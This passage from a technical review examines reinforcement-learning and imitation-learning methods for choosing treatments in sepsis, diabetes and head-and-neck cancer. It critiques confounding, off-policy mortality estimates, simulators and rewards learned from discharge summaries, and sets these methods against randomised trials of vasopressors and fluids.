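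Severity also involves more than one yes-or-no fact. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found the bias from the worked example in real data. They trained an outcome-based policy on 21,189 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III and sorted patients into 200 states. When they grouped patients in the ordinary way, by measurements and treatment history, some states mixed patients in septic shock with less ill patients. Doctors gave the two groups very different vasopressor doses, so they were evidently acting on differences the state didn't capture. Liu and colleagues explain that this mixing biases a policy against treatment, because healthier patients receive less of it and do better.

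To remedy this, they used the same data but gave more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, and then formed the groups again. Within each new state, patients with and without shock received much more similar doses than before.

Improving the states probably didn't remove all of the bias. A policy of no vasopressors and at most 100 ml of fluid every four hours still had an estimated value not significantly different from the clinicians'. Patients with septic shock probably wouldn't do as well with almost no support for their blood pressure. More likely, the treated patients were still sicker than the untreated patients in the same state.

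Yin and colleagues tried to balance severity during training by pairing each survivor with a patient who died but had a similar predicted risk. The off-policy estimate of their policy's performance, where higher is better, was 3.13 with this pairing and 2.75 without it. But they matched patients on their highest risk during the stay, which treatment can change. If bad ventilator settings made a patient deteriorate, the deterioration may be counted as part of the illness, which would hide the harm.

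They also rewarded each treatment according to how much it lowered the predicted risk of death over the next 48 hours. This can reward a helpful ventilator setting even if the patient later dies of something else. Without this short-term reward, the score fell to 2.93. The reward depends on the accuracy of the risk prediction, however, and a model trained on confounded records may predict that a useful treatment raises the risk.

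### Good and bad decisions in the same stay

Even if severity were recorded accurately, one label would still cover every decision in a stay. In the example, eight severely ill patients survived without A, and training on their records leads the learner to withhold it. Of the 52 severely ill patients who died, 40 had received the better treatment.

A real stay contains many more decisions than this. Suppose the imaginary pneumonia patient from the first table has 18 treatment windows and survives, although her doctor gave far too much fluid in one of them. ACIL counts all 18 decisions as examples to follow, including the mistake. If she instead dies from a mistake in the last window, ACIL counts the 17 good decisions before it as examples to avoid. Averaging over many patients reduces this problem if the same mistake leads to death more often than to survival, but it doesn't help with a mistake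 that nearly every doctor makes. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on ACIL but grades individual treatment steps instead of whole stays.

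## Smart Imitator: grading each treatment step in sepsis and diabetes

Perera and colleagues designed Smart Imitator to grade each treatment by how the patient's measurements change immediately afterwards, without training directly on deaths. In phase 1, it uses these grades to build three policies of different quality. In phase 2, it learns a reward that ranks the three policies by quality, then trains a final policy on that reward.

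### Rules for spotting a poor step

Perera and colleagues worked with clinicians to write rules that label individual treatment steps "nonoptimal", because they think it is easier to define a clear mistake than perfect treatment. In sepsis, a step runs from one four-hour window to the next. The two sepsis rules use the SOFA score, mean blood pressure and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

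| Measurement | Basic rule: poor if all three are true | Comparative rule: one point for each that is true |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA score | rises | rises |
| Lactate | rises, to 4 mmol/L or more | rises, to above 2 mmol/L |
| Mean blood pressure | ends below 70 or above 80 mmHg | falls, to below 65 mmHg |

Suppose the imaginary pneumonia patient receives too much fluid between hours four and eight. Her SOFA score rises from 8 to 9, her blood pressure falls from 66 to 64 and her lactate falls from 3.1 to 2.9. The basic rule does not label this step poor, because her lactate improved. The comparative rule gives it two points out of three.

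A clustering algorithm groups patients by their measurements, and the comparative rule labels a step as poor if it scores more points than the average for its group. A step that scores two points is therefore poor in a group that averages 1.2, but acceptable in a group in severe shock that averages 2.3. Unlike the basic rule, the comparative rule is meant to protect treatments that were the best available for a patient who was going to deteriorate anyway.

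Perera and colleagues write that the comparative rule penalises a treatment only when a demonstrably better one exists. Their formula does not check this, because it compares the results of individual steps, not the average results of different treatments. Suppose 100 patients in a group all receive the same treatment, and 30 of them score one point while the other 70 score none. The average is 0.3, so the rule labels the 30 steps above it as poor and the other 70 as acceptable. The rule will label some steps as poor in any group whose scores vary, even if doctors treated every patient perfectly.

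Random differences of this kind matter less with many patients. Differences in severity are more harmful. If a group still mixes more and less ill patients, the rule will tend to label strong treatment as poor, as ACIL does. Comparing similar patients should reduce this bias.

The diabetes rule is simpler and labels a treatment as poor if fasting blood glucose and HbA1c, which reflects average blood glucose over the previous two to three months, are both higher at the next hospital visit. Doctors usually aim for an HbA1c below 7%, but the rule has no threshold, so it can penalise a rise from 6.0% to 6.1% but never a fall from 11% to 10.9%. It also attributes the effects of everything that happened between visits, including changes in diet and missed doses, to the treatment. Perera and colleagues suggest that a comparative version might work better, but they used the simple one to keep the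 comparison with earlier methods fair.

### Building three ranked policies

Phase 1 uses 30% of the training data and produces three policies.

1. **The poor policy** ("nonoptimal") comes from behaviour cloning on the steps that the rule labelled as poor.
2. **The good policy** ("optimal") comes from ACIL's game with two discriminators. The unlabelled steps take the place of survivors' records, and the poor steps take the place of the records of patients who died.
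3. **The mixed policy** ("suboptimal") comes from behaviour cloning on artificial decisions. In each state, the algorithm takes the good policy's treatment with probability $\alpha$ and the poor policy's treatment otherwise.

Perera and colleagues acknowledge that the good policy may not be optimal, since the rule removes only clear mistakes. They work directly with recorded states instead of ACIL's simulated patient, which they consider too prone to error.

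They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for sepsis because its treatment varies so much, and suggest a higher value for conditions with more standard treatment. At 0.5, if the good policy gives a high vasopressor dose to 20% of patients in some state and the poor policy gives it to 60%, the mixed policy gives it to 40%.

### Learning a reward from the ranking

Phase 2 applies the three policies to the other 70% of the training data. For each recorded patient, the algorithm keeps the sequence of states and replaces the doctor's treatments with those that a policy would have chosen. This gives three artificial trajectories per patient, which the algorithm ranks as poor, mixed and good. It then adjusts the reward to make the loss

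$$-\log\sigma\big(C(\tau_j)-C(\tau_i)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

small for every pair in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$. $C$ is the total reward of a trajectory. If the better trajectory totals 5 and the worse one 3, the loss is 0.13, and with the totals reversed it is 2.13. This is the same model of rankings that T-REX uses, except that here the labelling rule supplies the ranking.

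Perera and colleagues add a second loss term, with a weight of at most 1, which they describe as a penalty for putting trajectories in the wrong order. As printed, the term treats whichever order the reward currently gives as correct, so it reinforces a wrong order instead of penalising it. The error is fairly harmless because, at that weight, the term can slow the correction of a wrong order but can't reverse it.

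The mixed policy seems to contribute little. Because all three policies face the same recorded states, its average total reward is simply

$$J_{\text{mixed}}=\alpha J_{\text{good}}+(1-\alpha)J_{\text{poor}}$$

for any reward, provided that cloning reproduces the mixture accurately. If the good policy averages 6 and the poor policy 2, the mixed policy averages 4. Any reward that puts the good policy above the poor one therefore puts the mixed policy between them automatically. The extra comparisons may make training steadier, but they contain no new information about which treatments are better. D-REX also ranks artificially worsened policies, but it runs them in a simulator, where a worse choice leads to different states. Here the patient's course stays the same whatever the policy does.

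The final policy is trained on the learned reward using deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with a neural network. This allows the policy to choose a treatment with a low reward now if higher rewards tend to follow, although those later rewards still come from the same short-term rules. The learned reward was higher on average for survivors than for patients who died. Perera and colleagues count this in its favour, but it is expected because survivors' measurements improve more often.

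### Results in sepsis and diabetes

The sepsis patients come from MIMIC-IV and the diabetes patients from Khoo Teck Puat Hospital in Singapore. Perera and colleagues compared Smart Imitator with five other methods, three of which imitate clinicians:

- **ACIL** learns from whole stays, as before.
- **IC-GAIL** is a version of GAIL for imperfect demonstrations. It normally needs an expert to rate how good each decision is, so Perera and colleagues used their comparative sepsis rule as a substitute.
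- **Policy optimization from demonstration (POfD)** combines GAIL with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it can explore beyond what the demonstrators did.

The other two are forms of outcome-based reinforcement learning. D3QN follows *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017). Its reward in this comparison combines survival with short-term measurements similar to those in the basic sepsis rule. Neural fitted Q-iteration (NFQ) uses the same reward with a different learning algorithm.

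For sepsis, the results were:

| Policy | Effective sample size | Estimated return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 37,915 | 9.40 | 21.36% |
| POfD | 91 | 3.85 | 18.63% |
| IC-GAIL | 251 | 7.44 | 18.25% |
| ACIL | 545 | 0.83 | 17.29% |
| NFQ | 80 | 12.80 | 16.04% |
| D3QN | 1,266 | 3.47 | 14.76% |
| Smart Imitator, basic rule | 733 | 19.66 | 12.15% |
| Smart Imitator, comparative rule | 860 | 20.40 | 11.87% |

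For diabetes, the outcome is the share of patients whose HbA1c is 7% or more at the end of treatment:

| Policy | Effective sample size | Estimated return | Estimated high-HbA1c rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5,452 | 3.16 | 73.57% |
| D3QN | 189 | 8.83 | 73.31% |
| ACIL | 48 | 8.56 | 71.27% |
| IC-GAIL | 341 | 7.53 | 68.67% |
| POfD | 357 | 6.21 | 66.44% |
| NFQ | 282 | 8.63 | 66.35% |
| Smart Imitator | 302 | 13.45 | 58.22% |

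Perera and colleagues report these as reductions of 19.6% in sepsis mortality and 12.2% in high HbA1c compared with the best other method. In percentage points, the reductions are 2.9 and 8.1.

In sepsis, both outcome-based methods had lower estimated mortality than all three imitation methods. The pattern did not hold in diabetes, where NFQ and POfD were almost level and D3QN barely improved on the clinicians. NFQ and D3QN share a reward, so the seven-point gap between them in diabetes must come from the learning algorithm. That gap is as large as the one between the best and worst of the five comparison methods, so these tables are a poor guide to whether it is better to learn a policy from imitation or from outcomes.

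The most informative comparison is between D3QN and Smart Imitator with the basic rule. Both use Q-learning with the same network design and nearly the same short-term measurements, so the learned reward is the main difference. Switching to the comparative rule lowers estimated mortality by only another 0.28 points, although that rule was meant to be much fairer to doctors with very ill patients.

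The paper gives conflicting numbers of patients. Its abstract reports 19,711 sepsis trajectories and 7,234 diabetes trajectories, but the methods section and the table of patient characteristics give 12,305 and 1,601 patients, and Perera and colleagues don't explain the difference. The results probably come from the smaller groups. The clinicians' effective sample size is the number of treatment decisions in the test set, which contains a quarter of the patients. With 12,305 sepsis patients, that is about 12 decisions per patient, out of a possible 18. With 19,711, it would be fewer than eight, which seems too few when survivors typically spent 92 hours in intensive care. For diabetes, 5,452 decisions are too few for a quarter of 7,234 patients, because the median patient made seven visits and everyone made at least two.

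### Where the mortality figures come from

No patient received Smart Imitator's treatment, so the 11.87% figure is an estimate. To obtain it, Perera and colleagues grouped patients' trajectories by expected return and calculated the average mortality in each group. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), an earlier study of outcome-based learning, used a similar method. It plotted mortality against expected return for 3,580 patients treated by doctors, then looked up the new policy's expected return on the curve.

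Such a curve mostly measures how ill patients are. Suppose half the patients are mildly ill, with an expected return of 15 and a death rate of 5%, and the other half are severely ill, with an expected return of 5 and a death rate of 35%. The doctors' average return is then 10. If we draw a straight line between the two groups, a policy with an estimated return of 13 would appear to cut the death rate from 20% to 11%. But the line is based on differences between patients, so it doesn't show that any treatment would give a severely ill patient a mildly ill patient's chances.

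The sepsis table gives another reason for doubt. POfD, IC-GAIL, ACIL and D3QN all have lower estimated returns than the clinicians, which should mean worse care, yet all have lower estimated mortality. ACIL has the lowest return in the table, but its estimated mortality is four percentage points below the clinicians'. Perera and colleagues plot a separate curve of mortality against return for each method, so the mortality figures probably rest on different scales of return. For NFQ, POfD and IC-GAIL, mortality rises with return along parts of the curve. In diabetes, D3QN has the highest return of the five comparison methods but the worst HbA1c result.

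The estimated returns depend on very little data. Perera and colleagues calculate them by reweighting recorded decisions, and define the effective sample size as the number of steps where the new policy's choices overlap with the clinicians'. For Smart Imitator with the comparative rule, this is 860 of 37,915 steps, or 2.3%. The test set contains about 3,080 patients, so at most 28% of them contribute any steps. Smart Imitator's estimated return is six times D3QN's, and D3QN has a larger effective sample size, but neither difference shows which policy would keep more patients alive.

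The stated uncertainty of the mortality estimate, 11.87% ± 0.01, can't include the effect of the limited number of patients. Even if all 3,080 patients had received the new treatment, a death rate near 12% would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, twice the difference between the two versions of Smart Imitator.

### The V-shaped curves

Perera and colleagues also plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose doctors gave. They expected a good policy to produce a V-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the doctor and the policy agreed. Smart Imitator's curves mostly had this shape, except for vasopressors or fluids in the most severely ill patients, for whom there were few records.

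A V-shaped curve is weak evidence. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had already shown this on MIMIC-III in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They drew the same kind of plot for a learned sepsis policy, a policy that chose treatments at random and one that never gave any treatment. All three policies produced a V-shaped curve, and the curves for vasopressors were indistinguishable.

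The cause is again the link between higher doses and sicker patients. For the policy of no treatment, the dose difference is the dose the patient received, so mortality is lowest at zero. The other policies look similar because researchers sort doses into levels, most of which cover doses that are tiny compared with the largest ones. Most recommendations are therefore close to zero on the scale of the plot. Perera and colleagues sort doses in the same way, into zero and four quartiles. Gottesman and colleagues advise against such plots and suggest asking clinicians to review the policy instead.

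### Do better measurements mean better care?

A step that improves blood pressure or lactate within four hours may still be bad for the patient. *Fluids in sepsis* (McMullan and Silversides, 2026), a review for anaesthetists, reports that the extra blood flow from a dose of fluid often disappears within an hour, while fluid that leaks into the lungs and other organs can do lasting harm. If the pneumonia patient's blood pressure holds up for four hours and her lungs fill with fluid the next day, Smart Imitator's rules count the dose as acceptable and may penalise whatever her doctor did later.

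The rules may also favour vasopressors because these drugs act directly on one of the three measurements. Blood pressure responds faster and more predictably to a vasopressor than to fluid, according to *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026). A policy that avoids steps ending in low blood pressure will therefore tend to give more vasopressors, whether or not they improve survival. The bias against treatments that sicker patients receive has the opposite effect, and Perera and colleagues' results don't show how far the two effects offset each other.

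McMullan and Silversides review trials in which short-term measurements improved but survival did not change significantly. In 1,000 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs, giving less fluid improved oxygenation and shortened ventilation but did not significantly reduce deaths within 60 days. In the ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial, doctors who guided treatment by blood flow to the skin gave less fluid than those who aimed to lower lactate, and their patients had less organ dysfunction after 72 hours. Mortality at 28 days did not differ significantly between the two groups.

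A well-chosen short-term sign can still be useful. In a later trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, doctors adjusted treatment according to how quickly colour returned to the skin after it was pressed. Compared with usual care, this improved a combined measure of death, time on life support and length of stay. Neither of Smart Imitator's sepsis rules uses this sign. The problem is smaller in diabetes, where HbA1c is itself an accepted treatment target.

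### Trials of vasopressors and fluids

Smart Imitator recommends more vasopressors than clinicians gave. Perera and colleagues say this adjustment is supported by trials that suggest "improved outcomes with increased vasopressor use", and cite *Vasopressors for shock*, a 2004 Cochrane review. Three large randomised trials have since compared giving less fluid with giving more. In two of them, CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS, the patients who received less fluid also received vasopressors earlier.

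| Trial | Patients analysed | Difference in median fluid | Deaths with less fluid | Deaths with more fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC (2022) | 1,554 | about 2,000 ml | 42.3% | 42.1% |
| CLOVERS (2023) | 1,563 | 2,134 ml | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| ARISE FLUIDS (2026) | 963 | 1,108 ml | 16.4% | 14.4% |

All the death rates are for 90 days, although CLOVERS counted only deaths before the patient returned home. None of the differences is statistically significant.

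*Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023), published two years before the Smart Imitator paper, reports the CLOVERS trial. The trial enrolled patients at 60 US centres who still had low blood pressure after one to three litres of fluid. For the next 24 hours, doctors either started with vasopressors and limited fluid, or gave fluid first and kept vasopressors in reserve. The monitoring board stopped the trial early because it had become unlikely to show a difference between the two approaches.

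Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) ran the ARISE FLUIDS trial at 51 sites in three countries and published it as *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*. They enrolled patients earlier, before most had received the full dose of fluid that guidelines recommend. In the early-vasopressor group, 87% of patients received a vasopressor within 24 hours, compared with 68% in the other group, and those in the early group typically started an hour sooner. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was less common with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%), but doctors knew which treatment each patient was receiving and may have reported this complication unevenly.

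These trials don't support the claim that more vasopressors improve outcomes in general, and they make the size of Smart Imitator's estimated benefit hard to believe. The confidence interval in CLOVERS extends to a reduction in deaths of 4.4 percentage points, while Smart Imitator's estimated death rate is 9.5 points below the clinicians' rate. A policy that chooses doses for each patient every four hours could do more than a fixed strategy for the first day, but to match that estimate it would have to reduce deaths by more than twice the largest reduction in the CLOVERS interval.

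The trials don't show that vasopressors are harmful, either. In the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand's statement *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, ARISE FLUIDS investigator Peter Jones concludes that clinicians can safely use either approach. If so, doctors who gave fewer vasopressors than Smart Imitator recommends were not making a mistake. A British trial, EVIS, is studying the same question. DataLookout's *Early Vasopressors in Sepsis*, a history of the trial's registry entry, shows that the organisers cut the target from 3,286 patients to about 1,000 and expected to finish measuring the main outcome in November 2026.

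Results from hospital records are less consistent than those from the trials. Hamadtalla and colleagues reviewed two randomised trials and nine observational studies of early vasopressors. Neither trial found a benefit on its main outcome. Four of the observational studies found lower mortality with an earlier start, one found higher mortality and three found no association. Another review, *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis*, found that observational studies showed a larger survival benefit from restricting fluids than randomised trials did. Smart Imitator learns from similar records, so it could pick up an apparent benefit that a trial would not confirm.

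Some patients may still need vasopressors sooner. The 2026 guidelines of the international Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggest giving fluid first and adding vasopressors if blood pressure stays low, but allow doctors to start both at once in unstable shock. Hamadtalla and colleagues found that starting early mainly benefited patients with very low diastolic pressure (the pressure between heartbeats) and others likely to need high doses. Smart Imitator's recommendation would be more convincing if the extra vasopressors went mainly to these patients, but Perera and colleagues break down its treatment choices only by SOFA score.

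## Combining clinicians' decisions with stated goals or safety limits

Smart Imitator uses hand-written rules to judge clinicians' decisions, so a poor rule leads to a poor policy. Researchers have also tried other sources of judgement, including a list of outcomes on which the policy should outperform the doctor, doctors' discharge summaries, and a safety limit on how a policy may optimise a stated reward.

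### Trying to beat the physician in head-and-neck cancer

In throat cancer, stronger treatment can lower the risk of relapse but leave the patient with lasting trouble swallowing, a dry mouth or a loss of taste. *Towards Superhuman Imitation Learning for Sequential Head-and-Neck Cancer Treatment Decisions* (Corna, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 676 patients at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas to train a policy to do better than physicians on both relapse and side effects. The policy decides whether to operate, whether to give chemotherapy before radiotherapy, and whether to give radiotherapy alone, with chemotherapy or not at all.

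The policy learns by trial and error on simulated patients. Yu, Hirpara and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Patient Digital Twin for Sequential Treatment of Oropharyngeal Squamous Carcinomas*, built the simulator from two models. A variational auto-encoder, the kind of network that ACIL uses, generates a patient's pre-treatment characteristics, such as age, smoking history and tumour stage. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, then predicts the rest of the record step by step, including the radiation dose, the patient's own symptom ratings from the end of radiotherapy to a year later, and whether the cancer has relapsed by year three. Together, the models can simulate a full course for any treatment plan. Tardini, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Treatment Selection in Sequential Systemic and Locoregional Therapy*, had also used a simulator for this cancer, but with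 deep Q-learning.

Corna and colleagues instead trained the policy on subdominance, a measure of how far it falls short of beating the expert. The idea comes from Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*. For outcome $k$, the version that worked best in the cancer study is

$$L_k(\xi,\tilde\xi)=\Big[\alpha_k\Big(\frac{f_k(\xi)}{f_k(\tilde\xi)}-1\Big)+\beta_k\Big]_+$$

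Here $f_k(\xi)$ is the outcome under the policy and $f_k(\tilde\xi)$ is the outcome under the physician, with lower values better. The brackets turn any negative number into zero, $\beta_k$ is the margin by which the policy should outperform the physician, and $\alpha_k$ is a weight that training adjusts.

Suppose the physician's patient rates her swallowing problems at 4 out of 10, with $\alpha_k=1$ and $\beta_k=0.1$. The loss is 0.35 if the policy's treatment leads to a 5, 0.1 if it leads to a 4, and zero if it leads to a 3 or a 2, so even matching the physician is penalised slightly. The policy therefore can't make up for a relapse by further improving an outcome whose loss is already zero. But because the total loss is the sum over all outcomes, the policy may still do worse on one outcome in exchange for doing better than the physician on several others.

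The printed ratio is undefined when the physician's value is zero, as it is for every patient who did not relapse. The program must handle these cases some other way.

The researchers state which outcomes matter, but they don't have to decide how many points of dry mouth are worth one relapse. This can work because, as *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) explains, a policy with zero loss on every outcome is at least as good as the expert on each of them, so it is acceptable however the expert weighs them. When some loss remains, the weights $\alpha_k$ affect the trade-off, and training shifts them towards the outcomes where the policy performs poorly.

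Subdominance also suits imperfect experts. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the objective depends mainly on good demonstrations, because poor ones are easy to beat. This works less well if the policy is compared only with the treatment that the same patient received. If that treatment was poor, the objective provides little incentive to improve the policy once it is slightly better than the treatment.

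### Four fewer relapses

The best version of the policy produced lower total toxicity than the physician in 73.7% of patients, and the other versions did so in at least 61%. Total toxicity is the sum of the outcomes, so it can be lower even when some symptoms are worse. Symptoms at the end of treatment were similar under the policy and the physician. The improvement came later, mainly in swallowing and taste.

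The policy prevented a relapse in 12 of the 137 patients in the test set (8.76%) and caused a relapse in 8 (5.84%), a net gain of four patients. If the policy made no difference to relapse, a split at least this uneven would still occur about half the time. The net gain over behaviour cloning was also four patients.

### A simulator with too many relapses

Yu and colleagues trained and scored the policy with the same simulator, so any error in the simulator can look like an improvement in treatment. The simulator's relapse predictions rest on little data, since only 188 of the 676 patients had a three-year result, and 35 of those had relapsed. The test set had 36 results, including six relapses. The simulator's accuracy score there (a macro F1 of 0.705) corresponds to catching four of the six relapses, with five false alarms.

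Relapse also appears to be far too common in the simulations. The comparison implies that 44% of patients relapsed under the new policy and 47% under behaviour cloning, but the recorded rate was 19%. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues gave rare results extra weight in training, which makes a model predict them more often. Since the simulator may be wrong by 25 percentage points, the three-point gain is weak evidence that the new policy is better. The simulator's symptom predictions are also rough, with a typical error of about two points out of ten for swallowing after a year.

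The simulator can be misleading about treatments that doctors seldom combine. Yu and colleagues report that it predicts fewer relapses and slightly more discomfort for a plan with surgery, early chemotherapy, and radiotherapy with further chemotherapy. But the eight treatment sequences they list cover 651 of the 676 patients, and none includes both surgery and early chemotherapy, so the prediction is mostly extrapolation.

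The simulator also keeps only the first round of treatment and the patient's condition at year three. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a man's cancer came back 830 days after treatment began. He then had two operations, chemotherapy and more radiotherapy, and was free of disease on day 1,113. The simplified record shows one course of radiotherapy followed by no evidence of disease, so the policy would learn that radiotherapy alone had worked. *Digital Twins for Targeted Therapy in Head and Neck Cancer* (2026), a review of simulated patients for this disease, lists clear validation as one requirement for doctors to trust them.

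### Learning preferences from discharge summaries

Corna and colleagues had to choose the outcomes in advance. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its standard from discharge summaries, in which doctors describe how a patient responded to treatment, what went wrong and how well the patient recovered.

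They used 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. A large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and gave the stay a score:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after a sudden decline that doctors might have been able to change |
| 2 | Died after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting problems, such as new dependence on dialysis, or left for a hospice |
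| 4 | Survived and partly recovered |
| 5 | Survived and recovered well |

The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much the summary revealed about sepsis treatment. Tan and colleagues then paired stays with different scores and trained a reward to give the better stay a higher total. If stay $i$ has the higher score, the loss is

$$w_{ij}\log\Big(1+e^{\,m_{ij}-(R(\tau_i)-R(\tau_j))}\Big),\qquad w_{ij}=(y_i-y_j)\,\eta_i\eta_j$$

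where $y$ is the score, $\eta$ the relevance rating and $R(\tau)$ the total reward. The margin $m_{ij}$ grows with the difference in scores. Without the weight and the margin, this would be the T-REX model of rankings. A pair with scores of 5 and 3 and relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 1.44. A pair with scores of 5 and 4 and ratings of 0.5 has a weight of only 0.25.

Once training has fixed the reward function, its value depends only on the patient's measurements and treatment in each four-hour window. The policy doesn't use notes either.

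The learned reward contains information beyond survival. Its correlation with how independently patients could live after discharge was 0.59, compared with 0.41 for a reward based only on survival. For days without organ support in the first week, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.38. The survival reward correlated more strongly with death (−0.64 against −0.57). When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients, all of these correlations fell to nearly zero.

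### How the policy scored

Tan and colleagues used the same Q-learning algorithm to train a policy on each of several rewards. They measured how far each policy's doses were from the doctors' and whether patients did worse when the distance was greater. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and how ill the patient was at the start. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in distance. The SOFA–lactate reward combines changes in SOFA score and lactate with survival.

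| Outcome | Narrative reward | Survival reward | SOFA–lactate reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (log-odds) | +0.48 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| Days without organ support, of 7 | −0.84 | −0.62 | −0.64 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.79 | +5.12 | +5.35 | −4.17 |
| Fluid per window (ml) | +61 | +18 | +17 | +15 |

The narrative policy is about level with the other two trained policies on death, but does better on recovery and the amount of treatment. The policies ranked similarly in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, after Tan and colleagues retrained them there.

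Much of that advantage could come from the way they measured it. As with the V-shaped curves that Gottesman and colleagues examined, a policy that recommends low doses tends to differ most from the treatment the sickest patients received, and adjusting for baseline measurements only partly corrects this. Some outcomes are also defined partly by treatment. A day on a vasopressor can't count as a day without organ support, and shock can't count as resolved while the patient is still on the drug. A policy that recommends less vasopressor will therefore score well on both outcomes, even if following it wouldn't help patients.

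The random policy shows the same effect in reverse. It recommends middling doses on average, far from the almost-zero doses that doctors in these records gave most often. Patients whose doses were far from the random policy's had more days without organ support and came out of shock sooner, presumably because they were less ill. A policy that never treats anyone would have been a better control.

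### Notes written after the outcome was known

Doctors write discharge summaries after they know whether the patient survived, so the language model scores the summaries with that information too. Two patients who received equally good care can therefore serve as opposite examples, as with ACIL's survival labels. The scores are also designed to reflect how ill patients were. For example, a patient who arrives with advanced cancer and dies slowly ranks above a previously healthy patient who dies suddenly, regardless of what the doctors did.

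The summaries may also repeat the doctors' mistakes. If a doctor gives too much fluid and attributes the resulting breathing trouble to pneumonia, the summary will probably give pneumonia as the cause too.

Three clinicians checked the scores for 150 summaries. The language model gave exactly the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed 74% of the time. This is good evidence that the model reads summaries much as doctors do. But the clinicians read the same summaries as the model, so they couldn't detect an error that a summary's author had missed. Tan and colleagues suggest that future work use notes from throughout the stay. Notes written before the outcome was known would reduce hindsight bias, though they would still reflect what the doctor believed at the time.

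### Inferring what not to do

Another approach, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, lets the researcher state the goal and uses clinicians' behaviour only to learn the limits. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) adapted it to work from hospital records alone. The work was motivated by an outcome-based sepsis policy, trained with the DDPG algorithm, that recommended dangerously high vasopressor doses and abrupt changes.

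The stated reward depends on the SOFA score $s_t$:

$$r_t=-0.25\tanh(s_t-6)-0.2\,(s_{t+1}-s_t)$$

The first term penalises scores above 6, where the risk of death rises sharply, and the second rewards improvement. When the imaginary pneumonia patient goes from 10 to 8, the reward is $-0.25+0.4=0.15$. The policy then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le\kappa$$

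where $c_t$ is the cost of a risky decision and $\kappa$ is the total cost allowed. The cost is the part that the algorithm infers from clinicians:

1. Train a model on the records to predict the next treatment, state and reward, given a target for the total reward.
2. Set the target unrealistically high and let the model generate 40-hour trajectories.
3. Train the cost to be low on clinicians' trajectories and high on the generated ones.
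4. Train the policy on the stated reward, subject to the limit on cost.

Step 2 assumes that a model optimising for an excessive reward will take unsafe risks. Nobody checks whether the generated treatments would harm a patient, so the cost may partly measure how artificial a trajectory looks.

The cost also depends on the patient's history. Fang and colleagues wanted a limit that would vary with what each patient can tolerate, unlike a fixed maximum dose. When they tried a hand-written cost for very large doses of fluid or vasopressor, the resulting policy gave almost no vasopressor.

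### Safe doses, or hardly any drug?

Doctors gave vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 2.27% of decisions. The DDPG policy recommended such doses in 7.44%, and the policy with the inferred limit never did. The rate of dose changes greater than 0.75 between consecutive windows was 2.45% for doctors, 21.00% for DDPG and zero for the policy with the inferred limit.

However, the highest dose the new policy recommended was 0.11, although doctors gave higher doses and the method was supposed to learn its limits from them. Fang and colleagues give the typical range as 0.1 to 0.2, so even the sickest patient would receive a dose near the bottom of it. They regard this as suitably cautious, but it could be dangerously low for a patient in severe shock.

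The evidence that patients would do better under the new policy is inconsistent. In a sample with equal numbers of survivors and deaths, 60.0% of the patients whose treatment was closest to the policy had survived, compared with 51.2% for DDPG. The figure was 58.9% for the same policy without any limit, so the limit added only about one percentage point. Fang and colleagues also compared ten policies, and the new policy had the best result when they reweighted recorded outcomes but the worst on the doubly robust estimate. That estimate combines reweighting with a model of future rewards, and even random treatment scored much better on it.

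The dose figures are also inconsistent. The policy's vasopressor doses typically differed from the doctors' by 1.13, compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. Doses between 0 and 0.11 can't be that much further from the doctors' doses than zero is, so the results must come from different policies, patients or units.

Fang and colleagues also found that patients with higher costs died more often, and concluded that the cost reflects the quality of decisions. But the cost rises with SOFA and lactate as well, so it may simply be higher for sicker patients.

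### When a habit becomes a limit

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes clinicians are optimal at both pursuing the reward and staying within safe limits. If most doctors give too much fluid, the cost function will score that as safe, and it may score a good treatment as dangerous if they avoid it out of habit.

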